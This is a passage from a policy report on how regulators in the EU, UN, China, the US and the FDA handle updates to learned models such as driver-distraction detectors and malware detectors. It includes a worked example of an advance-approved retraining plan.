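The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) require the system to warn a driver who looks down into the cabin for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. At lower speeds, down to 20 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The carmaker can add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that it has declared in advance. Fixed upper limits like these stop a system from learning to accept a driver's bad habits.

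An approval body then runs a spot check with at least one test driver, who looks at up to 14 types of location in the cabin, such as the lap, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. The driver tests each location at two speeds. If no warning comes in time, the driver repeats that test up to twice with different actions, and the system fails only if it also misses both repeats.

This is a lenient test. Suppose a system misses a share q of long glances, each independently of the others. It fails one measurement with probability q³, so with 28 measurements its chance of passing is

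(1 − q³)²⁸

A system that misses one glance in ten would pass the spot check 97% of the time, and one that misses one in five would pass 80% of the time. By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair, so an update that stopped the system from working for people wearing dark glasses could easily pass.

The carmaker's own evidence has to cover more. It must include repeated tests with human drivers, give the drivers' number and demographics, and show that the system works for a representative part of the driving population. The carmaker must also declare the conditions in which the system performs worse. It must design the system to minimise false warnings, but the rules set no maximum rate. The carmaker has to let drivers switch off the warnings, the system or both, and frequent false warnings give them a reason to do so.

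Two privacy rules affect how a carmaker can update such a model. The first lets the system use cabin cameras but not identify the driver, so returning to the general model at the start of each trip is legally safer than trying to recognise who is driving. The second stops the system from continuously recording or keeping any data beyond what it needs to function within a closed system. Customers' cars are therefore a poor source of training images, and the carmaker will probably need paid volunteers.

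UN Regulation 183 will extend similar rules beyond the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* records that governments adopted it in March 2026 by 35 votes to none. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as the expected start date for four of the five new regulations from that meeting.

### Filing in China and recalls in the United States

In China, carmakers have to file a wireless update with the industry ministry before releasing it, under a notice that the ministry and the market regulator issued in February 2025. If the update changes approved technical parameters, the carmaker also has to amend the vehicle's approval, and new or changed automated-driving functions need the ministry's permission. Carmakers may not use updates to hide defects. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, sets requirements similar to those in Regulation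 156 and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

The United States does not require government approval before a vehicle is sold. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and can release a retrained model without outside review. If they find a safety defect, they must report it to NHTSA within five working days, and must also notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. A wireless fix still counts as a recall, as it did for Waymo and Tesla. Carmakers can therefore repair a model quickly, but the regulator usually learns of a regression only after it shows up on the road, which could take a long time if the update fails mainly for a small group of drivers.

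### What the technical standards add

Three standards add some of the engineering detail. ISO 24089, published in 2023, covers the planning, packaging and delivery of updates, and the Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest standard to Regulation 156. Engineers who follow it should be able to show that the right software reached the right vehicles, but that software can still contain a worse model than the one it replaced.

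ISO 21448 applies more directly to learned models because it covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera and its software work as designed but fail to recognise a pedestrian in fog. Engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find the unknown ones, and they keep looking after the vehicle is on sale. A negative flip can make a previously safe scenario hazardous, so engineers have to recheck scenarios that an earlier version handled correctly.

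ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers dataset requirements, model training and evaluation, and monitoring in use. Engineers combine the evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough. After an update, they have to check whether each part of that argument still holds, including the claim that the training data represent current conditions.

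These standards help engineers decide what to investigate, but they don't set an acceptable loss of performance, which has to be justified for each product. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a company to assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after sale, it doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the company determined in advance and described in the original technical documents.

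The company must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later inputs. Self-poisoning, in which a model trains on its own wrong pseudo-labels, is one example. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and a plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance after sale.

These duties will apply later than first planned. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (originally August 2027). The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after sale, according to the Future of Privacy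 Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

The EU AI Act will have little direct effect on most models in this report. It leaves approved vehicles to the EU's vehicle laws, although lawmakers have to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret it, also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from its category of safety components. One exception could be a system that a haulage firm uses to monitor and evaluate its drivers, because the Act lists monitoring workers' behaviour and performance as high-risk.

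### Security products under the Cyber Resilience Act

Intrusion and malware detectors sold in the EU fall under a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Its duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Intrusion detectors belong to a class of important products that must be assessed by an outside body. Makers of malware detectors can assess their own products if they follow the relevant European standards.

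The Cyber Resilience Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but without the AI Act's exception for changes planned in advance. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. The product then counts as newly placed on the market, and whoever made or commissioned the change takes on the manufacturer's duties, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Commission's draft guidance called for judging each case individually, considering the product's purpose, its compliance and any change in risk. The final guidance, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, also covers substantial modification. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to refer to it.

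Monthly retraining on new malware would probably not count as substantial, because the Act's recitals exclude security updates that are designed to reduce risk and leave the product's purpose unchanged. Such an update can still make the detector miss old attacks that it used to catch. Extending a detector from office computers to hospital equipment might count as substantial, because that could change the product's purpose.

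The Act does not appear to require a test for this. Its requirements cover areas such as secure default settings, protection of stored data and the handling of vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must also test the product's security regularly, but a detector can be well protected against tampering and still miss half of all malware. European standards for particular products may add performance tests. The Act does not cover a detector that a company builds only for its own network, since the company does not place it on the market.

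### Advance approval, with a driver-monitoring example

Medicine has the most developed system for approving updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance on these plans extended it from machine learning to AI more broadly but otherwise changed little from the draft, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025). The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

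Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of such a plan: the planned changes; the method for developing, validating and installing them; and an assessment of their impact. Vehicle regulators have no equivalent under Regulation 156, but the same structure would suit a carmaker that wants to retrain a distraction detector for drivers wearing dark glasses.

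The first part would allow the carmaker to retrain the existing network on new infrared images, but only for cabins and camera positions that the authority has already approved. The carmaker could not change the 3.5-second limit, add a camera position or let the weights change inside the car.

The second part, the method, would specify how the carmaker recruits drivers and checks labels, and would require full retraining on old and new images together. The test set might contain 400 drivers in each of four groups (daylight, night, dark glasses and face masks), none of whom appear in the training data. To pass, the new model would have to be at most 2 percentage points worse than any previously approved version in every group, after allowing for sampling error. It would also have to meet a fixed minimum and produce no more false warnings per hour. The carmaker would then release it in stages,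 with agreed conditions for stopping.

The third part would assess what could go wrong. An update that improves detection for people wearing dark glasses might cause more false warnings for people with narrow eyes, who might then switch the system off. The assessment would also have to consider several updates together, since updates that are harmless individually might cause harm in combination.

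Suppose each group has 400 drivers, and each driver contributes one long glance. Among drivers wearing dark glasses, the old model detects 300 of the glances and the new one detects 360. At night, the old model detects 388 and the new one 376. The update detects 48 more glances overall, but its detection rate at night is 3 percentage points lower, so it fails the plan. The carmaker could add night images and retrain, or apply for an ordinary review and argue that the gain justifies the loss. It could not raise the limit to 4 points after seeing the result.

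### How the regimes compare

| Regime | What triggers review | Evidence required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approval; renewal of the maker's certificate | Records of versions, effects and validation | Carmaker first, then the approval authority |
| UN Regulation 155 | A new vehicle type; renewal of the maker's certificate | Threat assessment and attack monitoring | Approval authority |
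| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of an automated driving system | Safety case, tests and monitoring in use | Approval authority |
| EU distraction-warning rules | A new vehicle type, or a change that affects its approval | Spot check and the maker's tests with drivers | Testing body and approval authority |
| China's update rules | Every wireless update, with closer review of important changes | Filing and, for some updates, amended approval | Industry ministry and market regulator |
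| US recall law | A safety defect or breach of a standard | Defect report and remedy | Carmaker first; NHTSA can investigate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification that was not planned in advance | Technical documents, including accuracy, and a monitoring plan | The company or an outside body, depending on the system |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A substantial modification | Risk assessment and proof of product security | The company or an outside body, depending on the product |
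| FDA change control plan | A change outside the authorised plan | Results that meet the plan's criteria | FDA reviews the plan; the maker tests each update |

### Whether advance approval is a good idea

The case for approving an update plan in advance is strongest when a company needs to make similar updates repeatedly. If each update needs a six-month full review, the company may leave a failing model in service or save up many changes for one large release, which makes any regression harder to trace. A plan also commits the company to its tests and margins before it has an update it wants to release. Regulators can spend their time examining how good those tests are instead of reading nearly identical applications.

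One objection is that a plan can cover only the changes people foresee. A test set that represents this year's drivers or attacks may represent next year's poorly, so an update could meet every agreed criterion and still fail in new conditions. Updating the test set partly solves this, but it also lets the company choose easier cases.

Small permitted losses in performance can also add up over successive updates, as in the medical-device simulation described earlier, so an authority should require each update to be compared with every previously approved version.

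A more basic concern is that the company tests its own updates, so it may interpret an unclear rule in its own favour or retrain until one version passes by luck. An outside body could hold the final test set, limit the number of attempts and report only whether a version passed. This would cost more than self-testing but much less than a full review of each update.

Advance approval seems reasonable for retraining a distraction detector in cabins the authority already knows. It is harder to justify for a driving system whose update could change how the car behaves around pedestrians, because simulations and test sets cover only a small part of what the car will encounter. Malware detectors are also difficult because they need updates too quickly for individual review, but attackers will look for whatever the agreed tests leave out. A plan for them would need to allow new attack samples into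 the test set at any time, while keeping the old samples and the limits on acceptable losses fixed.
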